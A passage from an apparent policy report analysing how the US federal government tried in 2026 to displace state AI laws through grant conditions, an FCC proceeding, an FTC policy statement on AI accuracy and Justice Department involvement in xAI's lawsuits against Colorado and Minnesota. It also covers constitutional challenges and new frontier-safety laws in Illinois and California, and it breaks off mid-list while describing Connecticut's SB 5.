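A dispute over state telecom laws gives some idea of how a large state might respond to an AI condition. In November 2026, California accepted $1.4 billion in BEAD construction money. According to Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, consumer advocates and telecom lawyers had urged the state not to take it. They feared that the grant conditions would in effect nullify California's telecom regulations, including its net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites.

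California's utilities commission accepted the grant and told the Commerce Department in an accompanying letter that the terms were vague and did not override state law. Two days later, Neenan (2026) reported in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* that the administration gave the letter little weight.

California took the grant and said it would enforce its laws anyway, although Cochrane and Fitzhenry had thought it could afford to turn the money down. This puts off the conflict until Commerce tries to recover a grant. Another state with an AI law could do the same, but it would risk spending money that the government later demands back.

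### The limits on conditions

Congress may attach conditions to the money it gives states, within limits the Supreme Court has drawn from the Constitution's Spending Clause. In 1987 the Court let Congress hold back 5 percent of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The condition was clear, it related to the purpose of the funds (safe travel), and the sum was small enough to leave states a real choice. In 2012 the Court stopped Congress from threatening to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid money if the state did not expand the program. Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head", since a state could have lost more than a tenth of its budget.

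Agencies can impose only the funding conditions that Congress has authorized. Bullock describes the closest precedent for the BEAD threat, a case about transport grants. Trump ordered agencies to keep federal funds from "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The Department of Transportation then required every recipient of its grants to help enforce immigration law. A group of states sued and won a preliminary injunction.

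In November 2025 the federal district court in Rhode Island ruled the condition unlawful on three grounds: the department had exceeded its authority under the statutes that created the grants, had acted in an "arbitrary and capricious" way, which the Administrative Procedure Act forbids, and had violated the Spending Clause. Other judges do not have to follow a trial court's decision, and Bullock noted a month later that higher courts might not uphold this one.

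The states' argument about BEAD would be much the same. Congress wrote a formula for dividing the money, and nothing in the statute appears to let NTIA withhold a state's share to promote a policy that has little to do with broadband. Trump anticipated this objection in the order by claiming that fragmented state AI regulation threatens to undermine BEAD-funded networks and the growth of AI applications that depend on them. Bullock finds this "a hard argument to take seriously", and it is difficult to see how requiring an AI company to publish its safety plan would stop anyone from laying cable in rural areas.

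But two clauses of the BEAD statute make the states' case harder than the one in Rhode Island. One exempts NTIA's decisions on BEAD from the Administrative Procedure Act, so the states lose most of the "arbitrary and capricious" argument. The other covers lawsuits brought under the BEAD statute and lets a court overturn NTIA's decision only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state would struggle to prove any of those against an agency that was openly following a presidential order.

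A state could try to avoid the second clause by arguing that its lawsuit does not arise under the BEAD statute, because the state is accusing NTIA of acting outside that statute. Courts sometimes accept this argument, though Bullock calls it a narrow exception. A Spending Clause claim might also avoid the second clause, because it arises under the Constitution.

Bullock thinks the condition is arguably coercive, but coercion looks like the weaker part of the constitutional case. Divided equally among the 56 states and territories in the program, $21 billion is a one-time payment of $375 million each, a far smaller share of a state's budget than the Medicaid money was. The missing connection between AI rules and broadband is a better argument, and so is the timing, because states joined the program years before anyone mentioned an AI condition.

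On balance the legal theory is weak, but the government might win anyway because the courts may review so little. Bullock writes that "no one knows for sure" whether Commerce can withhold the money, though he gives the states at least a decent chance of winning. The states would have a stronger case if agencies withheld other discretionary grants under the order, because the two clauses that protect the government apply only to BEAD. The outcome would then depend on how much discretion Congress gave the agency that runs each program.

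### The FCC's missing power over AI

Without a Commerce list, the deadline for FCC Chairman Brendan Carr to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard has apparently never arrived. Broadband Breakfast's November account of the federal preemption moves did not mention an FCC standard.

The FCC had already touched on the subject in a proceeding about obstacles to building wired networks. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, and a group of state attorneys general filed comments in December 2025. EPIC describes the proceeding as an attempt to preempt state AI policy.

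If Carr does propose a standard, he will have to show that Congress gave the FCC power over AI, expressly or by implication. The FCC's main statute, the Communications Act of 1934, lets it regulate telecommunications services. The act defines telecommunications as carrying information of the user's choosing from one place to another without changing its form or content. A phone company does this when it connects a call, but a chatbot takes in a question and produces new text.

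After the AI Action Plan came out, Carr said the FCC was "taking a look" at whether the act covers AI. According to Bullock, the commission had never claimed significant authority over AI development. Biden's reporting rules for frontier developers were based on the Defense Production Act, and Bullock knows of no comparable statute for the FCC.

After reviewing the act and the court decisions on it, even Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preempting state AI laws, concluded that the FCC was "highly unlikely" to succeed. He called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that is usually on the other side of such disputes, essentially agrees.

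Two changes at the Supreme Court have made such an attempt harder than it would have been ten years ago. Judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Court ended that practice in 2024. It has also adopted the **major questions doctrine**, which requires clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. AI regulation would very probably count as such a matter, and the 1934 law does not mention AI.

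The FCC has lost a similar case before. In 2017 it gave up most of its own authority over broadband service and tried to stop states from writing net neutrality rules. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that the commission cannot preempt state law in an area it has no power to regulate. To displace SB 53, the FCC would first have to establish that it can regulate AI developers. That is a risk for an administration that wants less regulation, because a later chairman could use the same power to impose much stricter rules.

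### The FTC's theory of deception

On July 1, 2026, almost four months late, the FTC's two commissioners voted 2–0 to seek public comments on the agency's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Comments were due by July 31.

The proposal applies section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Under the commission's long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, on a point that matters to the consumer's decisions. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

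1. AI companies market their products as tools for solving problems, and so tell customers, "explicitly and implicitly", that the products give the best answers the technology can reasonably produce.
2. Customers believe this. The FTC cites one developer's finding that people accept AI output without further fact-checking more than 90 percent of the time.
3. A company that deliberately steers its system toward some other goal, without telling customers, is therefore likely to be deceiving them.
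4. The company's motive makes no difference. It may want to correct what it sees as "historical injustices", avoid public criticism or comply with a state law.
5. If a state law requires such steering, it requires what federal law forbids, and federal law prevails.

In its announcement, the FTC (2026) used Colorado's AI Act as its example of a state law that "appears to coerce companies" into altering their models' output. It said that federal regulation implicitly overrides such a law wherever the two conflict. This is conflict preemption, since the FTC Act does not expressly displace state law.

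Suppose a company sells landlords a tool that predicts which applicants will fall behind on rent, and advertises it as accurate. The company discovers that counting gaps in employment makes the predictions slightly better but also causes the tool to reject many more disabled applicants. To comply with a state discrimination law, it stops counting those gaps and doesn't tell the landlords. On the FTC's theory, the landlords paid for the best available predictions but received worse ones.

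Under the FTC's theory, a company does not break the law if its model simply makes mistakes, because the agency is concerned with deliberate design choices. A company can also avoid liability by telling customers what it has done. According to a summary that Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) credits to the FTC, the company must make clear it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested". Boilerplate is unlikely to be enough, according to Steptoe, and the proposal gives little guidance on what would be.

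### Why the preemption argument is weak

The option to disclose greatly weakens the argument for preemption. If the company in the example tells landlords that it dropped employment gaps to comply with state law, it deceives nobody and obeys both the state and the FTC. Preemption then can't be justified on the ground that complying with both is impossible. Steptoe recommends disclosure to clients who have to comply with both sets of rules. The FTC could still argue that the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted from section 5, but an honest notice prevents deception, which is what Congress wanted to stop.

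The FTC also needs to identify a state law that requires deception. Even Colorado's original act did not require companies to make any output false. By the time the FTC published its proposal, the governor had replaced that act with a weaker law that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The new law is an odd example of required deception because it makes companies tell people more about their AI systems. The commission knew about the change, since the summary refers to Colorado's "recently revised" act.

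Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) that the proposal asserts that a state law requiring companies to deceive customers "obviously conflicts" with section 5, but does not identify such a law. The groups do agree with the FTC that a company cannot excuse a violation of federal law by pointing to state law. If a state did order companies to give customers false answers and hide it, the FTC would have a good case.

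The groups also objected that the document was a policy statement rather than a rule. Under the FTC Act, only formal rules that define deceptive practices "with specificity" create legal duties, and general policy statements do not. Judges would not have to defer to the FTC's opinion on preemption. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) called the proposal an attempt to get around Congress, which had already refused to ban state AI laws. According to Bullock, the FTC had apparently never used the ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

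### What customers expect from AI

Even without preemption, the FTC could use its theory against companies, so it matters whether its claims about customers are right. The proposal says that people have no reason to expect "undisclosed ideological objectives" in AI systems. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation replied that the proposal cites no survey, study or complaint data for this, although the FTC requires companies to have evidence for their own claims. The figure on fact-checking suggests that people rely on AI answers, but they could do so without having any view on the developer's aims.

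The proposal also quotes advertising that supports the opposite conclusion. Elon Musk's xAI markets its Grok chatbot as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", while Anthropic describes Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". The groups argue that these are different promises and that customers choose between them.

A more basic problem is what "accurate" means. Researchers can count the errors of a system that looks for tumors in scans, but it is less clear what an accurate ranking of job applicants would be. A chatbot's individual factual claims can be true or false, but the three groups say accuracy becomes an incoherent idea when applied to the model's behavior as a whole. They also deny that a model has any original, truthful version for a state law to distort. The law firm ZwillGen had already raised that doubt about Trump's order, and in July its *Truth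 Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) added that the FTC had fundamentally misunderstood how companies build these systems.

This criticism works better for chatbots than for scoring tools, which are the systems Colorado set out to regulate. A scoring tool, such as the one that predicts rent payment, can be more or less accurate in the ordinary sense. For these tools, the better reply is that removing bias often makes them more accurate. A hiring model that learned from a biased manager's decisions will reproduce that manager's mistakes about good candidates. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* says that the FTC wrongly treats any attempt to deal with discrimination as a loss of accuracy. Reducing bias and improving accuracy do sometimes conflict, as in the rent example, but the FTC would have to show that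 for each system.

EPIC used the FTC's own statute to argue against the proposal. It said reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law and not to discriminate against them. It also argued that algorithmic discrimination is itself an unfair practice under section 5, because it causes substantial injury, such as the loss of a home or a job, and its benefits do not outweigh the harm. People can't reasonably avoid that injury, EPIC said, because they do not choose the software that screens them. The FTC had reasoned similarly in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had failed to test whether its facial recognition system's matches were accurate. The FTC found that the system had injured consumers, "especially" women and Black, Asian and Latino customers.

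The FTC is worried about the customer who buys or uses the tool, such as a landlord, while EPIC is mostly worried about the applicant whom the tool rejects. Section 5 can protect both, and the proposal does not explain why the landlord's wish for the best possible prediction should count for more than the applicant's right to equal treatment.

### The free speech objection

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation focus mainly on the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media companies engage in protected expression when they choose which posts to show and how. The groups argue that AI developers also engage in protected expression when they decide how a model should answer. They compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers that readers expect the truth, so any paper with undisclosed ideological aims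 must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer.

Critics also say that the FTC is taking sides. The examples of distortion in its statement are corrections for "historical injustices" and "so-called 'equity'", and it wrote the statement because Trump ordered it to. A future commission could use the same power against a model's answers on vaccines or climate science.

The objection is strong where the FTC would be judging a chatbot's answers on contested subjects, but much weaker for a tenant-screening score, which is closer to an ordinary product claim that the FTC has always been able to check. Opponents of state AI laws can also use the First Amendment, since many of those laws also make companies publish information. The three groups think that governments can probably require factual disclosures, such as a model's system prompt, but cannot make a company announce that it has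 put ideology ahead of accuracy.

### Still a proposal

Other civil rights groups asked the FTC to drop the statement, including the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), which wrote for itself and eight other organizations. In *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), the law firm BCLP found it curious that the FTC had asked for comments on a mere policy statement.

The FTC does not appear to have finalized the statement. Broadband Breakfast still called it "proposed" on November 29, four months after the comment period closed. Even a draft can influence companies. Steptoe advised clients to consider whether complying with state AI laws could change what users expect from their models, and whether their public claims about accuracy match what they design those models to do. A company that has to choose between a state's discrimination rules and a possible federal investigation might test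 less for bias, or at least document less of its testing.

The FTC could test its theory without a final statement by suing a company that altered its model's answers to comply with a state law and hid this from customers. The three groups accept that it may bring such a case. As of late November, no court had ruled on the theory.

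## The Justice Department and AI companies challenge state laws in court, 2026

The Justice Department met its deadline under Executive Order 14365, but it has pursued little of the litigation that Trump wanted. As of early December 2026, its only two known court filings against state AI laws were in cases that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought, one in Colorado and one in Minnesota. No court was known to have ruled that either state's law was unconstitutional or preempted. Colorado replaced its law before a judge could decide, and a federal appeals court put Minnesota's on hold without giving reasons.

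### The AI Litigation Task Force

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026, a day before the deadline. Her short Justice Department memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), mostly repeats Trump's instructions for the task force.

The attorney general or a designee chairs the task force. Its members come from the department's leadership offices, its Civil Division and the Office of the Solicitor General, which argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court. Bondi told the members to consult four White House advisers, including the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, about which laws to challenge, but she did not name any.

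The federal government sued Minnesota directly in 2026 over the state's ban on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and a judge ruled before the ban took effect. No similar federal suit over an AI law has come to light. The department has instead entered two private cases:

- In Colorado, it moved on April 24 to intervene, which would make it a party with claims of its own.
- In Minnesota, it filed a statement of interest on August 18. This gives a court the government's views without making the government a party.

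Even the task force's role in the Colorado case is unclear. The Justice Department's announcement did not mention the task force, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

Bullock had predicted "slim pickings" for the task force. There are few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with, and if federal rules plausibly preempted a state law that imposed large costs on a company, the company could sue without the department's help.

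### xAI's case against Colorado's AI Act

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026. The state's AI Act, which required developers and deployers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, was due to take effect on June 30. xAI asked a federal court to block it on four constitutional grounds.

xAI argued mainly on free speech grounds. It said the act would make its chatbot Grok adopt the state's preferred positions on contested subjects, force xAI to publish statements about how it reduces bias, and burden users' right to receive information, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. It said compliance would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model", as quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. This probably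 exaggerates the effect on a general chatbot, because the act exempted chatbots whose terms of use prohibit discriminatory content, unless they were a substantial factor in a decision about someone's job, housing or another listed matter.

xAI also argued that Colorado was regulating interstate commerce. It is a Nevada company based in Palo Alto, California, with no office in Colorado, but the act could apply to it if one of its systems affected a single Colorado resident. Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* adds that the company invoked the "horizontal separation of powers", the principle that one state may not govern the others.

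xAI's third claim was that the act was too vague to satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which requires laws to be clear enough for people to know what they prohibit. The company said the act did not adequately define "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" or "historical discrimination". It argued that because only Weiser could enforce the act, he could decide for himself what these terms meant. The act does define the first two at some length, so the objection is strongest for "historical discrimination", which appears in an exemption.

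xAI's fourth claim attacked that exemption, which let companies use AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers for the sake of diversity. xAI called this a race-based double standard with no compelling justification, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026), and said it violated the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause.

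### The Justice Department's narrower claim

The department's motion was its first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department told the court that the act endangered "the United States' position as the global AI leader", as quoted in Mekelburg's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*.

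The department, however, took up only the equal protection argument, which was about race and sex. Jenner & Block noted that it did not raise the act's effects on interstate commerce, although Trump's order lists that ground first. A 1964 civil rights statute may explain the choice, because it lets the attorney general join a private equal protection case about race or sex after certifying that the case is important to the public.

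The Equal Protection Clause binds states, not private companies, so the department had to argue that Colorado itself was responsible for discrimination. Barnes & Thornburg describes two theories. The first is that Colorado compelled discrimination, because a company that must prevent even unintentional disparate impact has to track its results by race and sex and adjust its system to help whichever group does worse. The second is that Colorado authorized discrimination by exempting programs meant to increase diversity.

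The compulsion theory would also cast doubt on federal law, which makes employers liable for disparate impact. If Colorado's rule forces companies to discriminate unconstitutionally, the federal rule may do so too. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in a 2009 case about a firefighters' exam that disparate-impact liability could conflict with the Constitution, but the Supreme Court has never resolved the question. Colorado could also point out that its act covered only "unlawful" impact.

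The challenge to the exemption has more recent support, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 against universities that considered applicants' race in admissions. But a company that advertises jobs more widely is not choosing among applicants by race. Even if a court found the exemption unconstitutional, it could strike that clause and leave the rest of the act in force.

### Colorado replaces the act

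On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung suspended enforcement of the act at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser, without deciding whether it was constitutional. His order barred the state from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurred up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law during the lawsuit. The parties had asked for the pause because legislators might replace or amend the act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*.

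Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The old act covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or loans. The new act covers technology that processes personal data and produces predictions or recommendations that materially influence such decisions (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

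Developers still have to give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses, the types of data used to train it and its known limitations. Deployers, such as a property company that screens tenants with AI, still have to notify the people affected. Mills does not list among the new duties the general duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, which was the part of the old act challenged under the compulsion theory.

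Mills lists risk management programs and impact assessments, the 2024 act's heaviest paperwork, among the replacement's requirements. This is doubtful, because the replacement relies mainly on notices to consumers, and the list resembles the 2024 act so closely that it may include some of that act's duties by mistake.

Weiser's office proposed rules under the new act on August 11 and scheduled a hearing for October 26. xAI's lawsuit was still open in early October, and Mills reported that enforcement remained suspended. But Chung's order concerned the 2024 act, and the state cannot enforce the new one until January. Courts do not usually rule on repealed laws, so xAI would probably have to amend its complaint to keep the case going.

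### How much the lawsuits had to do with it

The Trump administration singled out Colorado's act in December and joined a lawsuit against it in April, and the state replaced the act in May. This is not clear evidence that the pressure worked, because many of the state's own leaders had wanted to change the act since 2024.

xAI's complaint contains some of the best evidence for this. It quotes Polis's warning, when he signed the act, that it could "deter competition in an open market", along with similar concerns from five other leading Colorado Democrats, according to Kiowa County Press' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*. One of the five was Weiser, the defendant. Polis had also supported the federal moratorium, and when legislators postponed the act in 2025, they gave themselves one more regular session to rewrite it.

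The argument that the lawsuits led to the rewrite rests mainly on timing. Earlier attempts at a rewrite had failed, while this one succeeded five weeks after xAI sued. Legislators who wanted to keep the old act then faced the prospect of a long court fight against the federal government, with a state attorney general who had doubts about the law. But the pause in enforcement also removed the June deadline, which had been the strongest reason to hurry.

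The lawsuits probably helped people who already wanted a weaker law. There is little to suggest that Colorado would otherwise have kept the original.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools

The other law that brought the Justice Department to court, Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification," was much more popular. The legislature passed it in the spring of 2026 by 197 votes to one. Three women had told a committee that a man they knew and trusted had used AI to make sexual images of them and dozens of others, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Legislators also received an estimate that users of one new image tool, which the state identifies as Grok, had made 3 million realistic sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

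The law bars a company that controls a website, app or program from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person. Nudifying means showing an intimate body part that the original picture did not, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it belonged to the person pictured. The state can seek up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages. Liability is strict, so a company can break the law without knowing what a user has made.

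xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, and asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank refused it on July 31, and on September 4 he also refused a preliminary injunction. Judges in that region weigh four things before granting one: whether the company is likely to win, whether it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, how that harm compares with the harm an injunction would do to others, and the public interest.

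Frank ruled mainly on irreparable harm. xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law, and he doubted that a company that genuinely feared such harm would have waited that long. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* on AI Challenge Watch, a website that tracks these cases.

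The Justice Department had filed its statement while Frank was considering the motion. The department argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but it took no side on the injunction (Constantin, 2026, *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*).

Minnesota's law goes further than the federal Take It Down Act of 2025, which punishes people who publish such images without consent and requires platforms to remove them on request, but does not ban the tools. That difference alone does not mean that federal law preempts the state law, and xAI's lawsuit relies on the First Amendment rather than preemption.

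The filing also confirmed Bullock's warning that the child-safety exception in Trump's order would not keep the Justice Department from opposing child-safety laws in court, since Minnesota had presented its ban partly as a way to stop child sexual abuse material.

xAI appealed on the day it lost. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, blocked enforcement while it considers the case. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

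The Eighth Circuit had been strict about such requests earlier in the year. In February it refused to block Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, in a case brought by a state legislator and the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris. It held that the video's maker lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. In another 2026 case, described in the state's brief, it reversed an injunction because the trial judge had presumed irreparable harm from a likely First Amendment violation. The October order therefore suggests that the judges saw something in xAI's case that Frank had not, but they did not explain their decision.

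### The California cases

xAI had already lost a round in California, where it sued in December 2025 over a law that makes AI developers publish high-level summaries of their training data. The company said the law compelled it to speak and to give away trade secrets. On March 5, 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. He criticized its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The ruling was preliminary, but this judge did assess the merits of xAI's arguments, which Frank and Chung had not.

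Opponents of California's rules on election deepfakes had more success in court. In 2025, Judge John Mendez ruled that a law requiring labels on digitally altered campaign material violated the First Amendment, and struck it down. He also found that federal law preempted a companion law requiring large platforms to block deceptive election deepfakes. The state has appealed, according to Haynes Boone's *As Deepfakes Proliferate, Legal Protections Struggle to Keep Pace*.

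The companion case is a rare example of actual preemption in this area. It was decided under Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post and expressly overrides inconsistent state laws. Section 230 is less likely to protect AI developers, because their models produce the content themselves.

No court appears to have ruled on a challenge to SB 53, California's frontier safety law.

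### The dormant Commerce Clause

xAI's commerce argument could be used against almost any state AI law, since nearly every AI product crosses state lines. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively, even when Congress has done nothing. This inference is the dormant Commerce Clause.

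The test for excessive burdens comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona ordered a company that grew cantaloupes in the state to pack them there too. The company had been packing them just across the border in California and would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000. Arizona's only reason was to improve its growers' reputation. The Supreme Court struck down the order and held that a law with incidental effects on interstate commerce is invalid if the burden is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits.

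The Court made such claims harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. The pork producers admitted that California treated its own farmers the same way, but argued that a state may not in effect control business outside its borders. All nine justices rejected that as a general rule, and the producers lost.

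In September 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, relied on *Pike* to argue that some state AI laws violate the dormant Commerce Clause. According to Bullock, the firm said that proposals such as New York's RAISE Act are unlikely to produce the large safety benefits claimed for the state's residents and would impose heavy costs on companies across the country.

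Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, replies that whether a safety law will work is a policy judgment. New York's legislature made that judgment by a large majority, and the Court wrote in *Ross* that such choices "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives". He also points out that the Court distinguished the cantaloupe order in *Pike* from local safety regulation, which it had long accepted. He thinks Colorado's act and the main frontier safety laws would probably survive, but that courts would probably strike down a law that burdened out-of-state developers and exempted local ones.

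Bullock has the better argument, though *Ross* left more room for a challenge than his summary suggests. Six justices said courts can still weigh burdens against benefits under *Pike*, and five thought the pork producers had plausibly claimed a substantial burden. An AI company with solid evidence of its costs might do better than the producers did, particularly if the state could not show much benefit.

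xAI would need that evidence for its claim that Colorado might force it to retrain its model for the whole country. Its own conduct in Minnesota is unhelpful. xAI had changed Grok in that state before Frank's September ruling, according to eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*. A company that can adjust its product for one state will find it harder to argue that one state is regulating all the others. Switching off an image feature is much easier than removing bias from a model, however, so the comparison goes only so far.

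Colorado's act also applied only when a system affected a Colorado resident, so each application of the act had some connection to the state. The courts in the xAI cases have not yet decided whether a state AI law violates the dormant Commerce Clause.

### Compelled speech and banned tools

The free speech argument is harder to dismiss. NetChoice, a technology trade group, makes the broadest version of it, claiming that every stage of AI development involves "subjective, protected editorial judgments". On this view, a state that makes developers change a model's answers to fit the state's idea of fairness is telling them what to say. The industry relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which protects social media companies' choices about what to show. xAI also cited *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use its antidiscrimination law to make a designer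 create wedding websites for same-sex couples.

One answer is that Colorado regulated decisions about people rather than speech. If a landlord rejects a tenant because of a score, the state can treat the rejection as discrimination whether a person or a program produced it. The Supreme Court observed in 2006 that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring does not become a regulation of speech just because it can force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. This argument works well for scoring tools but is less convincing for a chatbot's answers on politics or history, which look much more like a publisher's work.

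*Moody* does not settle the chatbot question either. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wondered whether a company is still expressing itself if it lets an AI tool decide what to remove.

Disclosure rules raise a separate problem because they require companies to publish statements. States can usually require businesses to give customers plain facts about what they sell. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech, misinformation and similar content, because it considered those reports opinions on controversial subjects. A list of training data sources is closer to plain fact, while a statement about how a developer prevents "algorithmic discrimination" could require the developer to accept the state's view of a disputed idea. SB 53's safety frameworks fall between the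 two because they contain both facts about a company's procedures and its judgments about danger.

Minnesota's law restricts speech instead of compelling it. xAI calls it an "overbroad, content-based ban" that reaches lawful images as well as abusive ones. The objection has some merit, because the law takes its definition of an intimate part from the state's criminal code, and that definition includes the inner thigh. A realistic picture that puts a fully dressed politician in swimming trunks might therefore fall under the ban.

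The state replies that any free speech rights at stake belong to Grok's users, not xAI. It adds that because xAI is asking the court to throw out the whole law, the company has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh its legitimate ones. The state says xAI has not come close to showing this, and that the company concedes there is a compelling interest in stopping AI-generated sexual imagery.

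Strict liability may be the law's weakest point. In 1959 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller under an ordinance that punished people for having obscene books in their shops even if they did not know the books' contents. The Court reasoned that booksellers would stock only what they had read, so the public would lose access to lawful books too. An AI company liable for any image that gets past its filters might likewise block many harmless ones. xAI says it already has "rigorous protections", and it has sued users it accuses of evading them, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

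According to *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026), the Eighth Circuit may now decide how much an AI company must know or intend before a state can hold it liable. If the court requires proof of knowledge, Minnesota could rewrite the ban to cover companies that know people are using their tools this way and fail to stop them. States would find it much harder to legislate around a ruling that image generators are themselves protected tools of expression.

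## State legislatures and voters respond, 2026

Trump's executive order did not stop the states from regulating AI. Levy (2026) reported in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* that by June 2026 legislators had introduced more AI bills than in 2025, including some written by Republicans. The White House had more influence in Republican-led states, where its officials contacted legislators directly and several safety bills then stalled or shrank. In November, voters gave Democrats both houses of Congress and six more governorships.

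### What the new laws require

Illinois went further than any other state in regulating frontier models. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, making Illinois the third state with a frontier safety law, after California and New York. Large developers will have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, much as they do under California's SB 53. They will also have to hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement New York dropped from its RAISE Act.

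*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says the auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework. A company that promises little could therefore pass easily, but an outsider will examine the records of any company that ignores its ambitious promises. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, though the framework and audit duties start a year later.

Lawyers disagree about whether a third state law adds to the "patchwork" of state rules. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say it adds to an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's description fits better, because the main duties overlap and a developer needs only one safety framework. Illinois legislators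 estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so few large developers could avoid all three.

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, sets up a voluntary system in which a state agency designates "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. These organizations must show that they have the right expertise and use credible methods, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. In July, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described two kinds of audit under the bill, one that checks whether a system complies with state law and one that measures it against an "advanced safety standard". A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

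SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verification organization. It might still matter beyond California, because Illinois will require audits from 2028 and developers will need qualified firms to carry them out.

Connecticut passed the broadest of the new laws. Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5 in late May, and its 39 sections take effect in stages between October 2026 and January 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. The main parts cover:

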